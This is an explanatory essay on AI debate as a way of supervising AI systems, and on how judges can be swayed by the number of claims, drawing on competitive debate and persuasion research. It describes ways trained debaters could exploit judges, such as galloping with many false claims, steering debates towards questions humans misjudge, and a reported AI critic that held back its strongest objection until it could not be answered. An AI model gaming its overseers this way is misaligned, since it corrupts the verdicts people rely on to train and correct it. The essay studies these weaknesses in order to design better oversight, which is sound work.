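# How Human Judges Cope with the Number of Claims in AI Debate

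## What AI debate asks of a human judge, and why many claims are a problem

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the people in charge cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and developers train the systems on the verdicts. The judge might have to decide whether a piece of software is safe to run or whether a long scientific argument holds up, relying on little beyond what the two sides present. The judge may therefore pick the side that makes more claims instead of the side that is right, and the rules of the debate can make that mistake more or less likely.

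### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate. Two agents, often called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's false statement pass. The rules do not require anyone to lie, and both agents may give the same answer. But for experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one agent the wrong answer so that a win for the honest agent would show that honesty is an advantage.

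Their running example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Under this proposal, the judge can decide without hearing about beaches, prices or the weather in February. If there were a better objection to Bali, a strong Alice would have used it, so one line of argument between strong players is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a novice at Go can learn which of two professionals is better by watching one game and reading the final score.

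In an idealised model from complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks a single agent's answer can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once supplied. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The result assumes that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error.

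Debate with human judges rests on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. Their test used pictures of handwritten digits and an AI judge, an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. With six pixels, the classifier picked the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest agent took turns revealing them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Each agent revealed the same number of pixels and could not misreport one, so the experiment did not test whether a debater can win by sheer number of assertions.

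Under the proposal's rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered. One of the paper's mathematical examples shows why the AI debate rule can work. Suppose Alice gives the wrong count of the prime numbers below some enormous number. Then her count for either the lower or upper half of the range must be wrong too. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and so on down to a single number that the judge can check. The total is right only if every part is right, so one wrong part refutes it. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to still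 believe the convincing one.

### Why a judge's errors matter more in training

Misjudging one debate produces one wrong answer, but training runs a great many debates and makes whatever wins more common. The judge in training is often a model that imitates human verdicts, because human time is expensive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier for this reason. The debaters' arguments will improve over time if the judge can follow them and correct a bias once somebody points it out, but if the judge has exploitable weaknesses, the arguments will come to exploit them. The paper suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about research written by AI, which is that training for human approval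 concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) turns the worry into an explicit assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and it needs to assume "good human input", among other things. This means that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges actually receive. Random errors do little harm because they should average out over training, but systematic errors do not, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) names the biases of human evaluators as a source of them.

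Two judges who each get one debate in ten wrong look equally good on the debates seen so far, but their errors can affect training differently. If one errs at random, an honest debater still wins nine times in ten, so honesty remains the strategy worth learning. If the other errs only when the wrong side makes a dozen claims, debaters can learn to win with a false answer by making that many claims, because training is a search for strategies that win.

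Buhl and colleagues would test the assumption with trial debates, starting in fields like mathematics where researchers know the answers. They concede that good results there may not carry over to fields where the answers are unknown, that judges may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to say how low systematic error must be. They expect this to be among the most difficult parts of the case. A follow-up post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, adds that even if people answer nearly all ordinary questions correctly, trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge and could steer debates towards the few that people get wrong.

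### Claim volume, length and complexity

A claim here is one assertion that somebody could check or dispute separately from the others. Claim volume is the number of claims a side puts before the judge, which is different from the length of its argument. "The spillway leaks, the gauges stick and no inspector has come since 1998" makes three claims about a dam in thirteen words, while a speaker could spend two hundred words on the leaking spillway and make only that one claim. A judge who prefers a longer argument when the extra text adds nothing to its merit has a verbosity bias, which is a separate failing from being impressed by the number of claims.

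A word limit caps the length of a debater's turn, but the debater can still fit in more claims by cutting the support for each one. A claim budget prevents this by capping the number of claims directly. Longer cases also usually contain more claims, so a finding that judges favour long cases does not by itself show that the number of claims influenced them.

Complexity is a separate problem from the number of claims. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. That is one claim, but the judge may not know what most of the words in the lemma mean. Long chains of dependent steps can also hide a flaw that neither debater can find, which became the central problem in OpenAI's debates between people in 2019 and 2020. When there are many claims, each may be easy to follow and refute, but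 the other side runs out of time to answer them all.

### The Gish gallop

Debaters knew this tactic long before AI. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it the "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, a creationist who regularly debated biologists in public. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes debates in which the creationist might talk for 45 minutes or an hour. A typical claim, that the evolutionist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution, takes one sentence. To answer it, the biologist has to explain that Gould was talking about the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a famous scientist's word does not settle a question anyway. After a handful of such answers, the audience is left with what Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. They think the creationist may have been wrong about radiometric dating, but wonder why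 the biologist did not deal with polonium halos.

In a later definition, which the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) reported in 2023, Scott described the galloper's information as "accurate or not". A debater gallops by giving more information than the opponent can refute in the time available, so a debater with the right answer can gallop too.

This imbalance in effort is called Brandolini's law. *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, traces it to Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer who said in January 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Williamson (2016), in *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*, thought the law would be familiar to most researchers who had argued with pseudoscientists online. The factor of ten is folklore, however, and the newsletter article *Brandolini's Law* classes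 the law as a general observation, not an empirical fact. It suggests the safer claim that refuting nonsense often takes more energy than creating it.

Brandolini's law is compatible with the 2018 premise of AI debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The premise concerns who wins once both sides have concentrated on a single point, while the law concerns the work of answering every point. All of a galloper's claims might fail if examined, but most may never be examined. Whether the galloper then wins depends on what the judge makes of the unexamined claims.

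Scott's account is good evidence that practised debaters use the tactic and that opponents find it exhausting, but weak evidence that making many claims persuades audiences. The audiences she describes came largely from churches that supported the creationist, so many listeners had picked a winner before the debate began. Scientific American's *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), an opinion piece on the American presidential debate of June 2024, condemns the tactic but reports that polls a few weeks later showed no measurable effect from the debate.

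Scott's remedy was a tighter format in which one side speaks for ten minutes on a single agreed topic, the other rebuts for five, and the first replies for two. The roles then reverse on a new topic. This format limits the subject and the time, but not the number of claims a speaker can make in the ten minutes. Scott was also willing to face creationists on radio, where it was possible to interrupt and press a particular point.

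### Twelve claims in six minutes

A small example shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose Alice and Bob have six minutes each. Alice makes 12 claims, each taking half a minute. Bob needs a minute and a half to refute each claim, so he refutes four, leaves eight unanswered, and has no time to make his own case. Suppose also that all four refutations are sound and the judge accepts them.

Giving both sides more time would not help Bob answer a larger share of Alice's claims. If each side speaks for *T* minutes, and a claim takes *a* minutes to make and *r* minutes to refute, Alice makes *T/a* claims and Bob refutes *T/r* of them. He answers a share of *a/r*, here one third, whatever the value of *T*. Doubling both speeches produces 24 claims, of which Bob refutes 8 and leaves 16 unanswered. At Brandolini's ratio of ten to one, each refutation would take five minutes, and Bob would finish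 only one in his original six minutes.

One kind of judge counts each side's unrefuted claims. Alice has eight and Bob has none, so Alice wins, and she would win even if all twelve claims were false. She should add claims in front of this judge whenever making one takes less time than refuting one.

Another kind of judge treats the four refuted claims as a sample of Alice's reliability. If this judge starts with a uniform prior, every share of true claims, from none to all, seems equally likely before any are checked. After *n* checks, of which *s* came out true, Laplace's formula gives the expected share of true claims among the rest as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Since none of the four checked claims was true, that share is 1/6. The judge should therefore expect only one or two of the remaining eight claims to be true, so leaving them unanswered no longer seems to give Alice much of an advantage.

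Even so, under the same assumptions, the probability that all eight claims are false is only 5/13, about 38%. Alice is therefore still more likely than not to be right if any one true claim would be enough to establish her answer. But if her answer needs every claim to hold, the first sound refutation already defeated her case.

The figure of 1/6 rests on the assumption that the four claims were a random sample of the twelve, but Bob chose them, and he probably chose the weakest. Suppose he could tell exactly which claims were false and attacked only those. His four successes would then show only that at least four of the twelve were false. On the same prior, the number of true claims was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The average is 4, or half of the eight remaining claims. The judge also expected half to be true before the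 debate began, so the judge has learned nothing about the claims Bob didn't attack.

Real opponents fall somewhere between choosing claims at random and always picking the easiest targets. Bob might also have attacked the claims Alice relied on most, and if her best ones failed, the others deserve less trust than 1/6. The judge usually cannot tell how Bob chose. Picking the four claims at random would solve this, and several protocols backed by mathematical proofs likewise have the judge check only a few claims.

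### When more reasons should count

Several good, independent reasons should raise a judge's belief more than one does, so telling judges to ignore the number of reasons would be a mistake. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and hears a reason that is twice as likely to be available if Alice's answer is right as if it is wrong. The odds move to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Three such reasons, if independent, move them to 8 to 1, or 89%. A judge who gave the second and third no weight would stay at 67%, and one who threw out all three because a fourth had failed would return to 50%.

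The rule that one exposed flaw is enough therefore suits an argument like the prime count, where everything must hold, better than a case built from many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues saw this and suggested having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author has overstated it. A debater could also summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly where considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases. They wanted experiments because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

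Independence is the harder condition to check. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are treated as independent, the danger looks small. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, the danger is much greater than it looks, because a flaw in the theory would undermine every paper. They think debate has no good way yet to combine correlated evidence. In the smaller example above, three reasons that repeat one observation should leave the judge at 67%.

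Debaters also choose what to present. A capable AI system might be able to find twelve plausible reasons for either answer to a question, in which case the number of reasons would not help the judge tell which answer is true. The judge would have to consider how strong each reason is, and how many would still hold if one of the others turned out to be false.

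## Competitive debate: fast speech, dropped arguments and how judges score them

In American policy debate, a contest between school or college teams, judges come close to counting each side's unrefuted claims. Debaters have been adapting to this for more than fifty years, mostly by learning to make more arguments than their opponents can answer.

### How judges score a policy debate

Each team has two speakers. The affirmative team defends a proposal that falls under the year's topic, and the negative team attacks it. In high school, each debater gives an eight-minute constructive speech, which builds the case, and a five-minute rebuttal, and spends three minutes asking questions and three answering them, according to the debating magazine Rostrum (2015). College speeches are usually a minute longer. The constructive speeches come first, alternating between the teams, with a cross-examination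 after each. The negative team then opens the rebuttals, so the affirmative team speaks last. Debaters may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals.

The judge and the debaters all keep a "flow", a page of shorthand notes that usually gives each speech its own column, so that a reader can follow an argument across the page to its answers. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, explains in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) that under the "burden of rejoinder", a team concedes any argument it doesn't answer, and the judge treats that argument as true.

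Eckstein takes an example from the 2012 college championship final, which was about American support for democracy in the Middle East. The negative team argued that the affirmative's plan would use up political capital that President Obama needed for a bill on trade with Russia, and that this would eventually lead to nuclear war. If the affirmative ignored this argument, the judge would have to accept that the plan led to nuclear war. The affirmative could reply that Obama had no political capital to lose, and if the negative then missed that one short claim, its argument about the bill would fail.

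One reason to treat a dropped argument as true is that this discourages judges from supplying objections that nobody made. A commenter on Decorabilia's *LD mailbag* (2011), a post on a coaching blog, adds that if debaters could save their answers for the last speech, the other side would have no chance to respond. The convention settles only whether the argument is true, so a debater who dropped it can still try to show that it matters less than the others.

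### Why it pays to speak fast

"Spreading" means speaking very fast in order to make more arguments than the opponent can answer. Suppose an argument takes 100 words to make and 200 to refute, and each team has eight minutes. If both speak at 200 words a minute, one team makes 16 arguments and the other refutes 8, leaving 8 unanswered. If the first team speeds up to 300 words a minute, it makes 24 arguments and 16 go unanswered. The slower team can reduce that number to 12 by speeding up too, so it has good reason to. But the judge then has 12 unanswered arguments to deal with, compared with 8 when both teams spoke slowly.

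The fast team does not have to defend all 24 arguments. In its rebuttals it can abandon those that the opponents answered well and concentrate on those they missed. It can point out a dropped argument in one sentence, and it loses little more on the failed arguments than the seconds it spent making them. A judge who treated a side's refuted claims as evidence of its reliability would trust its remaining claims less, but a judge working from the flow has no particular reason to do that.

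The order of speeches adds to the pressure. The negative gives its second constructive speech and first rebuttal with only a cross-examination between them. In high school, these two speeches total 13 minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer them. In college, they total 15 minutes, and the affirmative speaker has six. If everyone speaks at the same rate, the affirmative has about two words for every five of the negative's.

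Fast speech also makes it harder to hear what needs answering. Eckstein puts the limit of passive comprehension at around 210 words a minute. In *Speed in L/D*, McCrady, a Maryland high-school coach, describes opponents of fast speakers who cannot take complete notes and become demoralised before they speak. McCrady feared that speed would spread because debaters would have to speed up to answer fast opponents.

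### How good the evidence is

The most detailed figures on speed come from finals of the National Debate Tournament, an American college championship. Southworth's 1996 essay *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* puts the speaking rate at over 200 words a minute in 1949 and 318 in 1990. The number of quotations grew much faster. The two teams together read 62 in the 1969 final and 192 in the 1984 final, and by 1990 debaters were reading seven times as many as in 1949. Since the speaking rate rose by less than 60%, speakers must also have shortened their quotations or spent less time on everything else.

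Later figures are rougher, and none comes from a systematic sample of debates. The Spokesman-Review reported an estimate of about 350 words a minute at the 2025 tournament, and Eckstein mentions rates of up to 400. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017), a doctoral dissertation critical of spreading, gives 450.

Both finalists in a debate may speak fast, so a rising speaking rate does not show that speed wins. In the 1969 final, Harvard used 32 quotations and beat Houston, which used 30. Southworth recalls that judges read no evidence after a debate in 1969 but that virtually all of them did by 1975, and thinks debaters responded by bringing more evidence. Electronic databases then made quotations easier to find.

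Most of the evidence about what judges reward is testimony. McCrady watched a round in which a debater speaking at over 200 words a minute beat an opponent who spoke at little more than half that rate and tried to answer everything. McCrady was not judging the round, learned the result much later and could only guess at the judge's reasons. McCrady also divides the judges who accept speed into those who can follow it and those who cannot but still give the fast debater credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage. The second group would be especially worrying for AI debate, but McCrady offers this grouping as a theory and does not estimate how many such judges there are.

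Corbit's dissertation studied the 2014 championship final of the Cross Examination Debate Association, a college league, and concluded that the judges' feedback reinforced speed and technical jargon. One final cannot show whether a slower team would have lost. The dissertation also cites a 1974 report that judges at first criticised these tactics in their written decisions. They gradually accepted the tactics as normal and coached their own students to use them.

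A statistical study tested whether tournament success was associated with fast speech, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon, and whether the three occurred together. The results supported none of its hypotheses. Perhaps when most teams are already fast, the remaining differences in speed matter less than preparation or choice of arguments. Coaches may also overestimate the value of speed because they remember the rounds in which it seemed decisive. The study measured speaking rate and evidence, so it does not show whether making more separate arguments helps.

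### Is spreading good for argument?

Defenders of spreading see it as training. A commenter on Decorabilia who moved from traditional to faster debating says speed puts more information into a round and makes debaters think about how arguments work. On this view, having too much to answer is useful because it forces debaters to decide which arguments matter. The commenter admits that bad fast debaters produce short, redundant and unsupported claims, but says bad slow debaters do too.

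Corbit objects that judges are rewarding a way of playing the game, since a team can fill the judge's flow with more lines than anyone could answer in the time without saying anything accurate or persuasive. Eckstein makes the related criticism that, because nobody has time to check each piece of evidence, debaters value it by how likely it is to win the round. They may look for an obscure argument the other side hasn't prepared for instead of one that is more likely to be true.

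The two sides are partly talking about different effects of spreading. It could teach students to think quickly and set priorities, and also make the verdict a less reliable guide to the truth. The second effect matters more for AI debate, which isn't meant to educate the debaters.

### Attempts to slow debate down

Lincoln-Douglas debate, in which one person argues against another, became a national high-school event in 1979, partly in response to the perceived excesses of policy debate. The league's guide, quoted on the blog Decorabilia, tells judges to base their decision on who better resolved the central questions "rather than on insignificant dropped arguments". But a reader of the blog complained that opponents made three main points with three or four subpoints each, and that judges often voted on whichever subpoints went unanswered.

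Deciding which drops are insignificant can be difficult. The blog gives the example of a debater who argues that private military firms are necessary because of their speed, flexibility, staffing and superior resources. An opponent replies that the country could introduce a draft. That answers the staffing point but not the other three, so the debater can fairly say that the opponent has dropped them. If any one of them would make the firms necessary, the drop is serious. If the firms are immoral whatever their uses, all four reasons may be irrelevant. But the opponent may not have time to explain this, while the debater has time to explain why the dropped reasons matter.

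Other rules target speed directly. For a college version of Lincoln-Douglas debate, the University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* encourages judges to warn debaters who speak too fast, and to give a loss to anyone who ignores the warning, even if that debater has otherwise won on the issues. Judges can therefore penalize speed even when the opponent can keep up.

Public Forum debate is a newer format with the same aim. According to the magazine America, Lincoln-Douglas had also become fast and technical by 2002, when Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pushed the National Forensic League to create Public Forum as a plain-spoken alternative. Its founders hoped to slow speakers down by rewarding deeper arguments. Using judges without debate training can also discourage speed. They are less likely to notice an unanswered subpoint, so debaters have less reason to make so many.

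New formats have not always slowed debaters down for long. Spreading moved from policy debate into the other styles, and it was still standard practice at Lincoln-Douglas events in 2018. Corbit describes college leagues that formed in protest against these tactics and later adopted them. A likely reason is that former debaters and coaches do much of the judging, so old scoring habits can carry over to a new format.

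Some evidence suggests that general audiences reward different behaviour. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) used a model to predict the winners of public debates decided by audience vote. Using only features of how ideas moved through the conversation, the model was right 63% of the time, or 65% with the most useful features selected, compared with 50% for guessing. Sides were more likely to win if they took up points from the discussion and more likely to lose if they kept returning to their own opening points. This is consistent with audiences valuing engagement over coverage, but the study was observational and did not compare sides by how many claims they made.

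### The World Universities rules

At the World Universities Debating Championships, by contrast, four teams of two debate a motion in seven-minute speeches. The championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* requires judges to decide as an imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter" would, someone well informed but with no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the motion. Speaking too fast to be understood doesn't help a team, because an argument can't persuade judges who don't understand it.

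Under the manual, much as in policy debate, judges should credit any reasonably plausible argument that the other teams have not rebutted, even if the discussion has moved on. But they must weigh it against the other arguments in the debate, and a team may safely ignore a claim that is both seriously implausible and marginal to the speaker's case.

The guidance on numbers is harder to interpret. The manual lists "the number of arguments the speaker makes" among the things that do not matter in themselves. But on the previous page, it bases an argument's persuasiveness on the "number of plausible reasons" for thinking it true and important, and on how clearly and powerfully the speaker explains them.

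The two statements are compatible if "argument" means a conclusion and "reasons" means the support for it. A speaker gets no extra credit for reaching five conclusions instead of two, but it is better to support a conclusion with three plausible reasons than with one. This makes sense when the reasons are independent.

But the distinction does not remove the incentive to make more claims. Suppose a speaker wants to close a dam and argues separately that it leaks, that its gauges stick and that nobody inspects it. The speaker could present these claims as three arguments for closing the dam, or as three reasons for the single argument that it is unsafe. The judge hears the same three claims either way, but the speaker clearly benefits from their number only in the second case.

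The manual limits this effect because judges are meant to give more weight to precise, detailed reasons and little or none to seriously implausible ones, rather than simply counting reasons. But it also tells judges to apply only "very minimal standards" when assessing how plausible a reason is and how much support it gives. A speaker with six passable reasons might therefore do better than one with two excellent ones, depending on how the judge weighs detail against number.

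### Judges who read the speech

Policy debaters prepare their speeches in documents, and some judges now read these documents instead of relying on what they hear. Truf, who judges debates and writes advice for students, traces the habit to online tournaments during the pandemic, when poor microphones and connections garbled the sound. Many judges kept doing it after debates returned to classrooms.

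Debaters may not know whether a judge will score the speech they heard or the document they were given. If they answer only what was audible, the judge may have read another argument in the document and mark it as dropped. If they answer the whole document, they spend time on arguments the opponent never delivered. Truf reports that debaters now use cross-examination to check for hidden arguments, and that some have stopped taking notes because they have the text in front of them. They retain few of the thousands of words in that text and understand even fewer. Truf asks judges to disclose how they record a debate, but does not ask them to stop reading.

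AI debates usually take place in writing, which removes the problem of unclear speech. Judges must still keep track of many claims, and according to Truf, reading can make this harder because incomprehensible delivery then hurts a speaker less.

Truf also reassures inexperienced judges that they cannot give an "incorrect" decision. If a judge missed an argument, the debaters failed to communicate it, and the decision is still final. That works for a competition, where the motion has no known correct answer. Lincoln-Douglas debaters prepare a case for each side of the same resolution, and a strong debater may win with both, though both cannot be right. Competitive debate can therefore show what judges reward, but not how often they pick the right side, which is what matters for AI debate.

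### Using policy-debate rules for AI

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former high-school debater, proposes borrowing the structure of competitive debate. It responds to experiments from MATS, a research training programme, in which one AI system proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. The critic had learned to save its most valuable objection for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer, so the judge heard no reply to it even if a good one existed.

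Policy debate deals with this by banning new arguments from the rebuttals and giving the affirmative the last speech. The post also recommends cross-examination, which OpenAI had tried in its debates between people, as a way to expose errors and bad citations. It suggests a cap on tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, as a time limit, but raises the possibility that models would respond by inventing a compressed language, much as people responded to time limits by speaking faster.

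A ban on late arguments could, however, increase the number of early ones. A critic that can't add objections later has a reason to raise all of them at the start, especially if the judge treats unanswered objections as conceded. Policy debate has both rules, and debaters pack the most arguments into its constructive speeches. An AI protocol that adopted the ban would probably also need a limit on the number of claims, or a judge who doesn't automatically give credit for dropped arguments.

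Two former debaters who work on AI debate replied that competitive debate is more useful as a source of warnings. David Africa compared training AI debaters on a judge's verdicts to how fashions spread among human debaters, who start speaking very fast or misusing phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. In reply, the post's author acknowledged having no experimental findings and suggested testing a policy-style protocol alongside a simpler one. Ethan Elasky suggested a narrower version of the ban, in which each side must present its full case at the start and may later add only direct responses to something new. Developers could train the judge to enforce this.

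Elasky also pointed out that requiring a complete opening statement would undermine the theoretical case for AI debate, which depends on exploring one branch of an argument too large to write out. If debaters must write out everything at the start, the judge can handle only problems in the class MA, which are much like NP problems except that the judge may use random choices in checking the written proof.

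## Mock juries and persuasion experiments that varied the number of arguments

Judges in competitive debate learn a scoring convention, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how other people react to a large number of arguments. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by giving some people more arguments than others and comparing their opinions afterwards. Extra arguments helped the case in some experiments, hurt it in others and made no difference in a few. The effect depends largely on how good the extra arguments are and how carefully people read them. It also seems to depend on whether people are judging one case or comparing two.

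### A simulated trial

Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) ran one of the earliest of these experiments, and one of the closest to a debate. They varied how many arguments the prosecution and the defence each made in a simulated jury trial. More prosecution arguments strengthened people's judgments of guilt, and more defence arguments weakened them.

This experiment is unusually relevant to AI debate because most later ones gave people only one side of an issue. But a shift towards guilt may have been reasonable, since people should become surer of guilt as prosecution arguments accumulate if each one is a separate piece of evidence. To test whether the number of arguments can mislead people, researchers need to add arguments that deserve no weight, or use a case with a known answer.

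### Careful and careless readers

Petty and Cacioppo ran the first of these experiments in 1984. Students read either three or nine arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university, and the arguments were either strong or specious. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives an example of each. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One specious argument was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates resembled racial discrimination. Some students learned that the exams might start the following year, which gave them a personal stake, while others learned that the change was ten years away.

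Students with little at stake were more persuaded by nine specious arguments than by three strong ones, while those with more at stake preferred the three strong arguments. For the students with more at stake, according to an account from the Rotman School of Management, going from three arguments to nine increased persuasion when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. The students with little at stake, who read less carefully, therefore made the mistake that AI debate needs to prevent.

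Petty and Cacioppo explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, which they set out at length in a 1986 book. People who are willing and able to think about a message judge it on its arguments. Others rely more on "peripheral cues", such as an attractive speaker or the number of reasons given, which can change an opinion without any thought about the content. They give the example of a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy a brand. A teenager who doesn't smoke might briefly think better of the brand simply because there seem to be many arguments for it.

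A paid judge working on a question that matters could still be swayed by the number of arguments, because the theory requires ability as well as motivation. Someone who wants to evaluate the arguments but cannot, Petty and Cacioppo write, "may be forced to rely on shortcut inferences" about whether the message is valid. Pay can make a judge try harder, but it cannot replace years of training in chemistry, and developers want AI debate for questions that the judge cannot settle alone.

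The opposing debater is supposed to make up for this by explaining what is wrong with an argument in terms the judge can follow. The theory therefore predicts that the number of claims will matter most when they are both hard to evaluate and unanswered. A debater who makes more claims than the opponent has time to refute produces many such claims.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, studied people who differed in how much they knew about an issue. Those who knew little were more easily persuaded by a long message, even though the extra length came from wording and not from additional arguments. A claim budget would not prevent this verbosity bias.

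### How firm is the finding?

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as dividing the academic year into three terms. Some students expected to discuss the proposal at a later session, and others expected to discuss something else. Among the 183 students analyzed, those expecting to discuss the proposal changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. For the others, the number of arguments made no significant difference, but whether the administrator had praised or insulted undergraduates did.

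In this experiment, the more involved students seemed to respond more to the number of arguments. This need not contradict the 1984 result, because six decent arguments should persuade an attentive reader more than two. The less involved students could also use the administrator's likability as a shortcut, so they may have relied less on number. However, the difference between the two groups' responses to number was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that one group responded more than the other. Students who had just read six arguments could recall fewer than three of them on average.

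The 1987 paper *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three. Some students were given a real stake by being allowed to vote on the questions in their own final exam. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement significantly affected any measure.

The 1984 experiment is the basis for the common advice to give motivated readers strong arguments and everyone else many arguments. A research project at Radboud University, *The quality and quantity of arguments*, began in June 2026 to check this advice. According to the project, other researchers have rarely replicated the 1984 experiment. Two exact replications, two approximate ones and a meta-analysis are planned, and the project will run until 2029. An older meta-analysis by Stiff, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive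 Message Cues*, pooled studies of how supporting information affects attitudes, but supporting information covers more than the number of arguments. The claim that careless readers count arguments still rests on a plausible theory and a few experiments, nearly all with students.

### Looking expert and looking pushy

More recent experiments suggest why extra arguments might make no difference overall. Bergman, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, proposed that a long list of arguments makes its author look more knowledgeable but also more intent on persuading. Rinaldo, in the newsletter article *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, summarizes the paper's five experiments, which involved more than 3,000 people. In one, 475 people read an email about a ballot measure that contained either one argument in favour or nine.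 The longer email made the sender seem more expert and more intent on persuading. The two effects were about the same size, and the longer email was about as persuasive as the shorter one.

When Bergman and colleagues told participants to listen to experts, nine arguments worked better than one, but when they told participants to be wary of people with an agenda, one worked better. Rinaldo also describes a study of marketing claims in which people's impressions of a product improved up to the third claim, after which scepticism grew. But further claims continued to help when the source had nothing to gain.

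Judges in an AI debate know that both sides are trying to win, and this could make them easier to sway with extra arguments. In the email experiment, extra arguments made the sender seem more expert but also showed how much the sender wanted to persuade, and the resulting suspicion offset the apparent expertise. A judge who already knows that the debaters want to win learns nothing new about their motives from a ninth argument, but may still take it as a sign of knowledge. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments judged two openly competing advocates.

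The effect of the instructions is more directly useful because developers choose what to tell their judges. But a warning about people with an agenda made participants favour the shorter message regardless of its merits. In a debate, the same warning could put an honest debater with nine good reasons at a disadvantage.

### When extra reasons weaken a case

Adding reasons can make a case less persuasive even when all of them are true and relevant. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) reported seven studies in which people putting together an offer included everything favourable, but people evaluating it liked it less when it included the minor items. In one case, a $1,750 scholarship seemed more generous on its own than with another $15 for books.

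Weaver, Hock and Garcia tested whether this also happens with arguments, using real "top 10" lists from public campaigns. Some people saw all ten reasons and others saw only the strongest. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Campaign | People | Measure | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking | 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 (two reasons) | 3.90 |
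| Vote | 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 (three reasons) | 5.54 |
| Attend the University of Michigan | 223 online participants | How convincing the advertisement was | 4.48 (one reason) | 4.01 |

People designing a message did not expect this. Of 51 Michigan students asked which advertisement they would use, about 83% chose the one with ten reasons.

Another experiment gave people three or ten reasons to exercise. The shorter list worked better only for people who enjoy thinking hard, who rated their likelihood of exercising at 4.99 after three reasons and 3.66 after ten. Among people who enjoy it less, ten reasons did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. This fits the 1984 experiment, in which weak arguments put off only the careful readers. But the analysis included only 54 people, and the experiments on smoking, voting and exercise all measured intentions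 shortly after people read the list. None of these experiments involved an opponent or a question with a correct answer.

### Adding and averaging

The usual explanation is that people average arguments when they evaluate a case but add them up when they present one. A simple version of averaging fits several of the results above. Suppose a reader scores each argument from 1 to 7 for how well it supports a proposal, then averages those scores with a neutral initial opinion of 4. With three arguments scored at 7, the reader's opinion is (4 + 7 + 7 + 7)/4, or 6.25. With nine, it rises to 6.7 because the initial opinion counts for less.

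If the reader instead sees the three strong arguments and six milder ones scored at 5, the result is 55/10, or 5.5. The milder arguments favour the proposal but still lower the reader's opinion of it. A reader who added scores rather than averaging them would treat every argument scored above 4 as a gain. Nine weak arguments scored at 2 give 2.2, worse than the 2.5 from three of them, as happened with the careful readers in 1984. If the arguments score 4, the opinion stays at 4 however many there are, which might be why the number of arguments had no effect in the 1987 experiment.

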